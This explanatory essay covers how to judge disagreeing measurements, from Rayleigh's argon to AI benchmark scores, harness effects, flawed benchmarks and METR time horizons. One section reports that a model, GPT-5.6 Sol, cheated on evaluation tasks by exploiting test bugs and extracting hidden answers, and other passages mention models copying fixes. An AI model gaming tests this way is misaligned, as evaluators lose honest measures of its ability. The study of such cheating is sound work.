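These features suggest tests for any pair of results that disagree, including results from AI evaluations. The tests below start with the apparatus and end with the theory, because errors in a method are much more common than discoveries like argon. The notes to an annotated edition of *Argon* say that people who pursue such discrepancies usually find a flaw in one of the methods.

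1. Run the same apparatus somewhere else, as NIST did with BIPM's balance for Newton's constant. If the result changes by more than the uncertainties allow, at least one uncertainty was too small, and there is no need to suppose that the methods measure different quantities. If the result stays the same, the original staff and building are probably not to blame. The design could still be wrong, or the method could be measuring something different from its rival.

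2. Change one component at a time, as the H0 Distance Network did when it removed methods from its calculation of the Hubble constant. If one change closes the gap, the cause involves that component. If the gap persists through every change, the remaining suspects are the parts that nobody changed and the assumption that both methods measure the same quantity. It also helps to make the suspected cause stronger, as Rayleigh did when he used more nitrogen from ammonia.

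3. Add a third method that shares parts with both rivals. In the proton radius dispute, the Toronto experiment used ordinary hydrogen, like the older measurements, but the 2S–2P interval, like the muonic one. It gave the smaller radius, which pointed to errors in the older measurements. The larger radius would have supported a real difference between electrons and muons. The nitrogen that Rayleigh and Ramsay recovered from magnesium was a similar test, because it came from air but had passed through ammonia. It was light, so the heaviness had to come from something that the magnesium left behind.

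4. Trace the inputs that the methods share, such as the old kilogram, on which both routes to the Planck constant relied. If all the results on one side share an input that could be wrong by enough to explain the gap, they should count as one result until someone checks it. If each side has several methods with nothing in common, a single error can't explain the gap, and different quantities or a wrong linking theory become more plausible. This test often requires only reading, so it may be sensible to do it first.

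5. Look for a variable that predicts the gap. For Regnault's mercury thermometers it was the type of glass, which is a property of the instrument, so the thermometers were at fault. For lead it was the ore, which is a property of the thing measured, so the samples really differed. If nobody can find such a variable, several unrelated errors are more likely. A variable that someone picks after seeing the data is weak evidence until it predicts new results.

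6. Ask what theory the comparison assumes. For the two neutron lifetimes, it is that practically every decay produces a proton. If such an assumption is wrong, both measurements could be right. If the comparison needs no theory, as when two laboratories measure the same frequency in the same atom, the gap must come from an error or from chance.

### Why a claim of different quantities must make a prediction

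A laboratory can always defend a bad measurement by saying that it measured something else. Suppose laboratory B, which found the steel rod 25 micrometres longer than laboratory A did, says that it measures "contact length" and A measures "optical length". This would explain a gap of 250 micrometres, or a gap in the opposite direction, just as well as it explains the gap of 25. It also gives the machine shop no reason to trust laboratory B's reference bar. If this defence were always accepted, no measurement could be wrong, which is one of the objections to operationalism.

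Now suppose laboratory B says that it measured the rod at 23 °C and A measured it at 20 °C. If temperature explains the gap, the two laboratories should differ by only 2 or 3 micrometres on an invar rod of the same length, because invar, an alloy of iron and nickel, expands about a tenth as much as steel. If laboratory B's reference bar is worn instead, the gap will be about 25 micrometres for both rods. The shop can test this by sending an invar rod to both laboratories.

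A claim that two methods measure different quantities should therefore predict something that an error in either method would not. Ideally, its supporters should state that prediction before anyone tests it. Rayleigh and Ramsay opened their 1895 paper with a passage from the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who wrote that scientists work out what a hypothesis implies and only then examine other facts "to see if their ulterior results are found in Nature".

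Argon met this standard, since the size of the gap predicted its density to within 5 percent. Isotopes met it more clearly, because the theory came before the measurements and predicted that lead would be lighter in some ores and heavier in others. An unnoticed analytical error might have made all the radioactive samples seem too light, but it would be unlikely to make the thorium samples seem too heavy while making the others seem too light.

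The idea that chemical nitrogen contained single atoms also led to a prediction that the gas would become heavier in storage, and Rayleigh rejected the idea when the gas didn't. Some chemists thought that argon might be a form of nitrogen with three atoms per molecule, and he tested this proposal in the same way. Such a gas would be 21 times as dense as hydrogen, but Ramsay's measurements never reached even 20. Ordinary nitrogen would have had to make up about 14 percent of the argon to explain the difference, and the spectroscope could easily detect 2 percent.

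By this standard, the proposal that some neutrons decay into dark particles was worth taking seriously, because it predicts the results of beam experiments that count electrons.

The requirement must be met before accepting a claim of different quantities, but not before considering one. When Rayleigh wrote to *Nature* in 1892, he could not have predicted anything about argon, and he suspected the wrong gas of being unusual. He and Ramsay later acknowledged how improbable it seemed that a gas so abundant and widespread had gone unnoticed for so long. Until he had something to test, the best he could do was report the two densities separately and ask for suggestions.

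## How much do AI capability scores depend on how the test is run?

Rayleigh traced the difference between his two densities of nitrogen to argon by changing one part of his apparatus at a time. The apparatus in an AI test is mostly software, and readers usually see only the final percentage. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games and, on the same day, 99.9 percent on the same games with different software around it.

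### How testers make a score

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests whether AI systems can complete difficult jobs on a computer's command line. Producing a score on it takes six steps:

1. Choose the tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66, in areas such as software, science and security.
2. Choose the model, including its version and safeguards.
3. Choose a *harness*, the software around the model during the test. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and sets rules for retries and limits.
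4. Set the effort and budget. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before acting, and testers also limit time or money. In one test on unsolved mathematics problems, the research organisation Epoch AI allows one attempt per problem, $300 and 72 hours.
5. Mark the results. In Terminal-Bench, a program called a verifier checks the finished work.
6. Turn the marks into a number, usually the percentage of tasks passed.

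Each step in running a test can cause a *method effect*, the part of a score that comes from how the test is run and not from the system tested. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) count prompt formats, settings and the execution environment as part of what testers measure.

Even versions of a model with the same weights, the numbers it learns in training, can score differently. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 share their weights, but Fable 5 is the public version. In Anthropic's harness, Mythos 5 scored 88.0 percent on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1 and Fable 5 scored 84.3, according to R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026). One likely reason is that the public version refuses some requests. Refusals are common enough in this kind of test that two tasks were removed from Terminal-Bench 4.0 because of them.

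### Sampling error

A test contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained. If a model would solve a share p of all tasks of a certain kind, and the test uses n of them, chance alone gives the score a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model that solves 58 percent of 66 tasks, the binomial standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42/66) = 0.061, or about 6 percentage points. Halving it would take 264 tasks.

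Many differences on leaderboards are smaller than one standard error. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs such tests independently, gives the top three models on its *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* leaderboard scores of 67.2, 65.2 and 64.1 percent. The gap between first and third is about half a standard error. Keller and colleagues complain that some benchmark reports leave out error bars altogether.

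Testers often run each task several times, which reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but not in the choice of tasks. Similarly, more readings of the steel rod could not correct for a short reference bar. A leaderboard from the data company Snorkel AI gives one model 27 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a margin of 3.8 points, while the formula gives a margin of 5.5. Two models that both scored 12.4 percent have different margins, so the leaderboard's calculation must use more than the score and the number of tasks. It probably reflects the variation between repeated attempts. That margin would be right for a claim about these 66 tasks, but too small for a claim about command-line work in general.

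### The harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple-looking games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which created the games, says people can solve all of them, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public ones.

ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when the conversation grows long it uses *compaction*, which replaces older material with a summary. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on the semi-private games:

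| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different effort settings. The gap between the two harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. An analysis of variance, which divides the spread among these twelve scores by source, attributes 85 percent of it to the harness and 8 percent to effort. The remaining 7 percent arises because effort matters a great deal in one harness and hardly at all in the other. These shares describe one model on one test, and the Provider Adapter scores are so close to 100 that an effect of effort might not show.

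OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the probable cause in July. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent on the public games, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

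OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own runs support the explanation. In the cases that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and finished about 3.7 times faster in the Provider Adapter harness, as expected if it no longer had to repeat its reasoning.

ARC Prize now publishes both figures, with labels. It treats the Standard figure as the one to compare across companies, because every model gets the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. Both figures are correct for their test setups, just as both lengths of the steel rod were correct for the temperatures at which they were measured.

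Comparing scores from different harnesses is an error. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. OpenAI's launch table also puts the two figures side by side, with a footnote about the harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 percent, which is still a very large improvement over Sol.

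Testers also can't correct for the harness by adding a fixed number of points. The richer memory added 25 points to Sol's score on the public games and 36 to Astra's on the semi-private ones. Testers have no equivalent for harnesses of the known expansion coefficient that lets a metrologist correct a rod's length for temperature.

### Faulty tasks and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 real bugs from open-source software. OpenAI's engineers audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least 59.4 percent of the audited problems had serious flaws. In one, the marking program requires a function name that the problem description never mentions, so many correct solutions fail.

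This amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set. A model that solved every sound problem and no flawed one would score about 84 percent, and the best score at the time was 80.9 percent. But models had also seen some answers in training. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some tasks. The flaws lowered scores and memorization raised them, and nobody can say by how much for any particular model.

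Because OpenAI audited problems that a model had failed, it was likely to catch tests that were too strict and miss tests that were too easy. Experimenters who look for mistakes only when a result seems wrong run the same risk.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final check found 200 such tasks, and a separate group of software engineers found 249. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* audits the whole set and calls 15 to 24 percent unsolvable. The two estimates partly count different things, because OpenAI's includes tasks whose tests let incomplete solutions pass, and a model can solve those easily.

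The best models score about 80 percent on SWE-bench Pro. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, at least a third of the broken ones must count as solved. Some of them count as solved because their tests are too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* also reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied fixes from the projects' own records.

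Correcting tasks often moves every model's score in the same direction. FrontierMath originally contained 350 very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The wiki systems-analysis.ru breaks this down into 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models' scores rose but their ranking stayed similar.

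*Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports the same pattern in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Of its 89 tasks, 28 had defects, some of which appeared after release because the tasks relied on outside software that later changed. Fixing the defects raised the scores of 19 AI agents by up to 12 points, but the rankings before and after had a correlation of 0.958. As with the master bar that two laboratories shared, the error largely cancels in the difference between two scores. Old scores may therefore still show which of two models is better, even where the percentages are wrong.

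Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, argues that errors at different stages of a test multiply. If task design keeps 70 percent of the valid signal, simulated users 80 percent and marking 75 percent, only 42 percent is left. Caban calls this a heuristic, and it ignores something the SWE-bench audits show, which is that errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. Caban's examples are more convincing. In one benchmark, agents that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. In another, changing the AI model that played the customer shifted success rates by up to 9 points.

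### Two organisations, one test

Developers usually publish the first scores for their own models, and outside organisations then run the same tests. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Artificial Analysis (2026) give these percentages:

| Model | OpenAI's table | Artificial Analysis, main index | Artificial Analysis, in OpenAI's Codex harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 59 | 56 |
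| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55.8 | 52 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3 | 40 | 37 |

For Astra, the developer's figure lies between the two outside figures. Each task is worth 1.5 points, so the disagreement is about one task. This is reassuring about OpenAI's own scoring, at least on this test.

OpenAI's table puts Astra 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1, while Artificial Analysis finds a 7-point lead, so OpenAI did not exaggerate its own model's advantage here. But OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting. If six settings were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of the six would on average be almost 4 points too high. Artificial Analysis avoids this bias by reporting results at maximum effort.

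Dividing the gaps in this section by their sampling errors gives a tension, as for two laboratories:

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap | Tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, OpenAI against Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 1.1 | 8.6 | 0.1 sigma |
| Astra against Fable 5.1, OpenAI's table, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 0.2 sigma |
| Mythos 5, OpenAI's figure against Anthropic's harness, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 0.7 sigma |
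| Astra against Sol, Artificial Analysis, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 19 | 8.5 | 2.2 sigma |
| Astra, two harnesses at maximum effort, ARC-AGI-3 | 35.9 | At most 10 | At least 3.6 sigma |

The last row assumes at least 25 games, the number in the public set. All the rows treat the two scores as independent, but both come from the same tasks, and an easy selection of tasks raises both. The true errors are therefore probably smaller and the tensions larger. The 3.7-point difference for Mythos 5 may well be real, and it matters for ranking models. OpenAI's figures put Sol 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, but with Anthropic's figure for Mythos 5 the lead is only 0.8 points.

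### The mix of tasks

Astra leads Sol by about 20 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it leads by 1.5 points, 87.27 to 85.77 percent, in the outside runs listed in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. Both models solve most of the older tasks, which leaves little room for a difference between them.

The mix matters even more when a single number combines several tests, as in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. OpenAI's launch table used version 4.1.1 of the index, which gives Fable 5.1 65.7, Astra 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Artificial Analysis then moved to version 4.3, which includes Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a new test of office automation, and on which Fable 5.1 and Astra tie at 53 and Sol has 47. Astra's lead over its predecessor, Sol, grew from 0.3 points to 6, and its 4.5-point gap behind its rival, Fable 5.1, disappeared, although none of the three models had changed.

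### From marks to a time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, does not report a percentage. It estimates a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Its testers have the model attempt about 230 tasks that would take a person anything from a second to more than 20 hours. They then fit a curve to the results:

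p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in this step. The fitting program penalised steep curves, so every curve came out slightly too flat. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks. If the slope β is 1, the curve reaches 50 percent at 8 hours, but if β is 0.8, it reaches 50 percent at 11.3 hours. The penalty therefore made strong models' horizons too long. When METR removed it in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 percent, although no model's answers had changed.

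The same curve can also give a model a shorter horizon when it does better. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the horizon dropped to 9 hours. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50 percent at a shorter task length.

METR tried several other reasonable curves, which changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public similarly cut it from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

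The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80 percent of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true length, which is a wide range given that horizons are measured in task length. Correcting for this might cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 by another 25 to 40 percent, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. Most of these changes stay within the published confidence intervals, which often extend by a factor of 2 in both directions.

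About a month before the correction, METR had also replaced its set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the change from 170 tasks to 228, with 31 instead of 14 that would take a person at least eight hours. Human testers had actually completed only 5 of those 31, so the lengths of the others are estimates. METR changed its testing software at the same time. For Claude Opus 4.5 it measured the effect of each change:

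| Tasks | Software | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 289 |
| Old | New | 270 |
| New | New | 320 |

The intervals, 110 to 1,268 minutes for the first value and 170 to 729 for the last, exaggerate how much the values should differ by chance. They allow for an entirely different set of tasks, but the two sets overlap heavily. The 11 percent increase may therefore be less negligible than the intervals make it look.

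Other models' time horizons changed much more. GPT-5's rose by 55 percent, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose, the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and it accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" in exchange for a better test. Its definition of a time horizon doesn't specify which tasks to include, much as "the length of the rod" didn't specify the temperature.

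## Which AI capability estimates differ because they measure different things?

METR's definition of a time horizon does not specify what counts as completing a task. This became a serious problem in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The same runs gave a 50 percent horizon of about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which Sol cheated.

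### One set of runs, three horizons

METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies the task forbids. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its standard harness.

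| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| METR discards the run | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counts as success | Over 270 | – |

A simplified example shows why the horizon changes so much. Suppose a model attempts ten 16-hour tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 67 percent (four out of six) if the testers discard those runs, and 80 percent if cheating counts as success. Rearranging METR's curve gives the horizon h from the success rate p on tasks of length t:

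h = t × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the slope β is 1, the three success rates correspond to horizons of 10.7, 32 and 64 hours.

The three figures measure different things. The 11.3-hour figure covers tasks that Sol completed within the rules, so it is the one an employer who wants honest work needs. The 270-hour figure covers any task that Sol can get a marking program to accept, including by cheating. The 71-hour figure estimates what Sol would do if it never cheated. It is the weakest because it assumes that Sol would have solved the tasks it cheated on as often as other tasks of the same length. If Sol cheats mainly when it is stuck, the estimate is too high. Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated also left METR without data on several informative long tasks, so the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

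*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026), a paper about machine-learning models used as measuring instruments, distinguishes two kinds of change to a measurement procedure. Some should leave the quantity alone, such as using a different instrument, and others redefine it, such as measuring the temperature of a surface instead of the air around it. Running Sol again on the same tasks is a change of the first kind, while a new rule about cheating redefines the horizon. The rule changed Sol's horizon by a factor of at least 24, whereas the statistical interval around the 11.3-hour estimate spans a factor of 8. Most of the doubt about Sol's horizon is therefore definitional uncertainty, which more runs would not reduce.

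The three figures also contain ordinary errors, and METR regards none of them as robust. METR can only penalise the cheating it detects, so undetected cheating would make the 11.3-hour estimate too high. Prompts and task wording also affect how often a model cheats. With clearer instructions, Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly, so 11.3 hours may underestimate its ability. The 270-hour figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. If METR closed the loopholes and reran the test, the three figures should converge, because there would be little cheating left to classify.

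METR relied on other evidence to decide whether Sol was dangerously capable. Based on OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend, it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6's and below Claude Mythos's.

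### Success half the time or four times in five

METR's definition specifies the success rate, so time horizons at two different rates can't contradict each other. Similarly, a high jumper may clear 2.20 metres half the time and 2.05 metres four times in five. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 percent. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, opens with the 50 percent figure.

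The 50 and 80 percent horizons come from the same curve, and the ratio of the first to the second gives its slope. By the formula above, that ratio is 4^(1/β). For Opus 4.5 it is 10.7, so β is about 0.58. The same curve gives a 98 percent horizon of about 22 seconds. This estimate is very uncertain, because a few failures on easy tasks can change the slope considerably, but it shows why a 50 percent horizon of almost five hours doesn't mean that anyone can safely delegate five-hour tasks.

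Some of the gap between the horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes may still be an error, because METR published these figures before it corrected its overly flat curves, which exaggerate the gap.

METR's data also support more than one growth rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, the 50 percent horizon doubles every 131 days for models released since 2023 and every 89 days for models released since 2024. A single doubling time describes the whole period only if the horizons grew at a constant rate. If growth sped up, a fit that starts earlier gives a slower average. The choice of start date matters for forecasts, because horizons that double every 89 days grow about 17-fold in a year, while those that double every 131 days grow about 7-fold.

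The data are too noisy to show by themselves that growth sped up. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. That range covers 2.2 doublings, or almost 200 days of progress at the faster rate. According to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks had estimated lengths of one to four hours, where the leading models' horizons lay during 2025. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* also gives reasons to doubt METR's human completion times. The people being timed could abandon tasks, mostly had to stop after eight hours, and counted toward the average only when they succeeded. This probably makes the hardest tasks look shorter than they are, which would affect the newest models' horizons most.

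### These questions or questions like them

An ordinary benchmark percentage can also refer to either of two quantities, which NIST defines in its February 2026 report AI 800-3. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* is its performance on the wider set of similar questions.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and a model always answers the same 80 correctly and always fails the other 20. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent, and repeating the test adds no information. But its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 4 points, because another 100 questions might include 16 or 24 that it can't answer. Now suppose a second model has an 80 percent chance of answering each question correctly. One attempt at each question leaves an uncertainty of 4 points in both quantities, and 16 attempts at each reduce both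 uncertainties to 1 point.

Real results mix both patterns. NIST compared two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83 percent. In one, the models solved word problems about tables of data, and in the other they judged whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their performance varied more from one table question to the next. More attempts at each question would therefore reduce the uncertainty in generalized accuracy less on the table task.

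Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company can use the narrower confidence interval for benchmark accuracy to compare the models on a particular set of questions, but it needs the wider interval for generalized accuracy to predict how they will perform on new ones.

Even the wider interval depends on the benchmark's questions being representative of a universe of questions that is often unclear. NIST found that one science benchmark's own difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for models, so a new set written to match those labels might be easier or harder. Memorization is simply an error here, because it makes the score too high an estimate of generalized accuracy.

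### Passing the tests or satisfying the maintainers

Many people use benchmarks to judge how useful a system will be. Caban describes a study that compared how AI agents performed with simulated customers and with real people. The tests with simulated customers underestimated the agents on difficult tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones, so no single correction would turn one result into the other.

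SWE-bench Verified requires only that a fix pass the automated tests, but in a real project the *maintainers*, the people responsible for the code, also have to accept it. To measure this difference, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes written by AI systems released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix.

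The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent. To allow for this strictness, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so 34 percent became 50 percent. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the models' fixes that pass the tests.

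The standard error is probably too small, because a rate based on 47 fixes is uncertain by about 7 points. Including that uncertainty raises the standard error of the gap to about 4 points, but the gap is still more than 5 sigma, so chance doesn't explain it.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes suggest that the two methods measure different things and that the tests are sometimes wrong. They rejected some fixes because the code was verbose or didn't follow the project's standards, which the tests don't check. They rejected others because the fix didn't solve the problem or broke something else, which the tests should have caught. The difference in standards also affects comparisons between models, since GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than Anthropic's models'.

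METR does not claim that the models were unable to write acceptable code, because each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas people usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might close part of the gap. It is also unclear whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance rates, but with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 ± 12.1 when METR included only models that were the best available at release.

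### What "faster" means

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). Not long before, METR had reported that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours. METR worried that readers would take the slowdown to mean that AI tools were not capable or useful in general (METR, 2025).

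The two findings are compatible. The horizon describes what a model can do alone on tasks that testers can grade, while the trial measured how much time skilled people saved on code they already knew well. If a developer can fix a bug in 30 minutes, a tool that can also fix it saves no time when explaining the problem and checking the result take 40 minutes.

METR (2026) described a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the original trial took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). The 47 new ones took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these results unreliable. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one avoided issues that would take 2 hours with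 AI and 20 without. This systematic error probably makes AI look less helpful than it is.

Even with a perfect trial, researchers would have to choose between three quantities, which METR (2026) defined in May. Suppose an engineer works eight hours a day and writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to code), spending an hour on each. AI then halves the time each pull request takes, so the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

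- On the old tasks, AI reduces the work from eight hours to six, a gain of 33 percent.
- The new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI and now take eight, a gain of 50 percent.
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from √16 to √32, a gain of 41 percent.

The three answers differ more as AI improves. If AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, the gains are 67 percent on the old tasks, 200 percent on the new ones and 124 percent in value. People do more of the work that AI has made faster, including some that wasn't worth doing before.

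If this argument is right, estimates of speed should be higher than estimates of value. METR (2026) found this pattern in a survey that asked 349 technical workers about AI's effect in several ways. The table converts the trial results to the same scale, where 1 means no effect.

| Evidence | Quantity | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | Speed on tasks chosen before METR decided on AI use | 0.84 |
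| Trial, late 2025, returning developers | The same | 1.22 (0.92 to 1.61) |
| Trial, late 2025, new developers | The same | 1.04 (0.92 to 1.18) |
| Survey, early 2026 | Self-reported value, median answers | 1.4 to 2 |
| Survey, early 2026 | Self-reported speed, median answer | 3 |
| Records of seven METR staff, January 2026 | Time saved on tasks they did with an AI agent | 1.5 to 13 |

The order fits the theory, but several of the higher figures are probably also wrong. In the early 2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. Two of the survey's three questions about value should have given about the same answer, and METR was surprised that they didn't. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.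 METR (2026) also describes the figures from its study of staff records as a soft upper bound on the true gain.

### Writing code and releasing software

A larger study found a similar gap without relying on people's opinions. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier who had not. After developers had adopted all three kinds of tool, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, their *commits* (saved sets of changes) rose by 180 percent. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent.

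Here the case for different quantities is strong, because one research design produced all three figures. Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by bottlenecks. AI writes code, but people still review it and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for human attention. In a simple version of their model with one stage and equal weights, output is

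Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If X rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by only 24 percent. Even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by just 26 percent.

The 180 percent figure is an average of individual percentage changes, so a developer who goes from one commit a week to two counts as a 100 percent gain, the same as one who goes from 100 to 200. The effects were larger for less active developers, so total commits probably rose by less than 180 percent. The 30 percent figure for releases comes from a much smaller sample, because the researchers could include only developers who had released something shortly before adopting a tool. For one of the agents, the analysis of commits included 57,377 developers and the analysis of releases included 7,335. Some of the gap between 180 and 30 percent could therefore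 reflect a difference between the two groups.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies at least a doubling of a researcher's output, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In Demirer and colleagues' data, agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code more than eightfold but releases by only 20 percent. Those data cover software releases by open-source developers, not research results at Anthropic, but the comparison suggests that the assumptions connecting code to output matter more than the amount of code.

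### Knowing biology and working in a laboratory

AI models have outperformed experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, experiment planning and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether this helps beginners in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models of the time, without the safety filters that might have blocked some answers.

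Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was higher on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (69 percent compared with 55 percent), but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full group.

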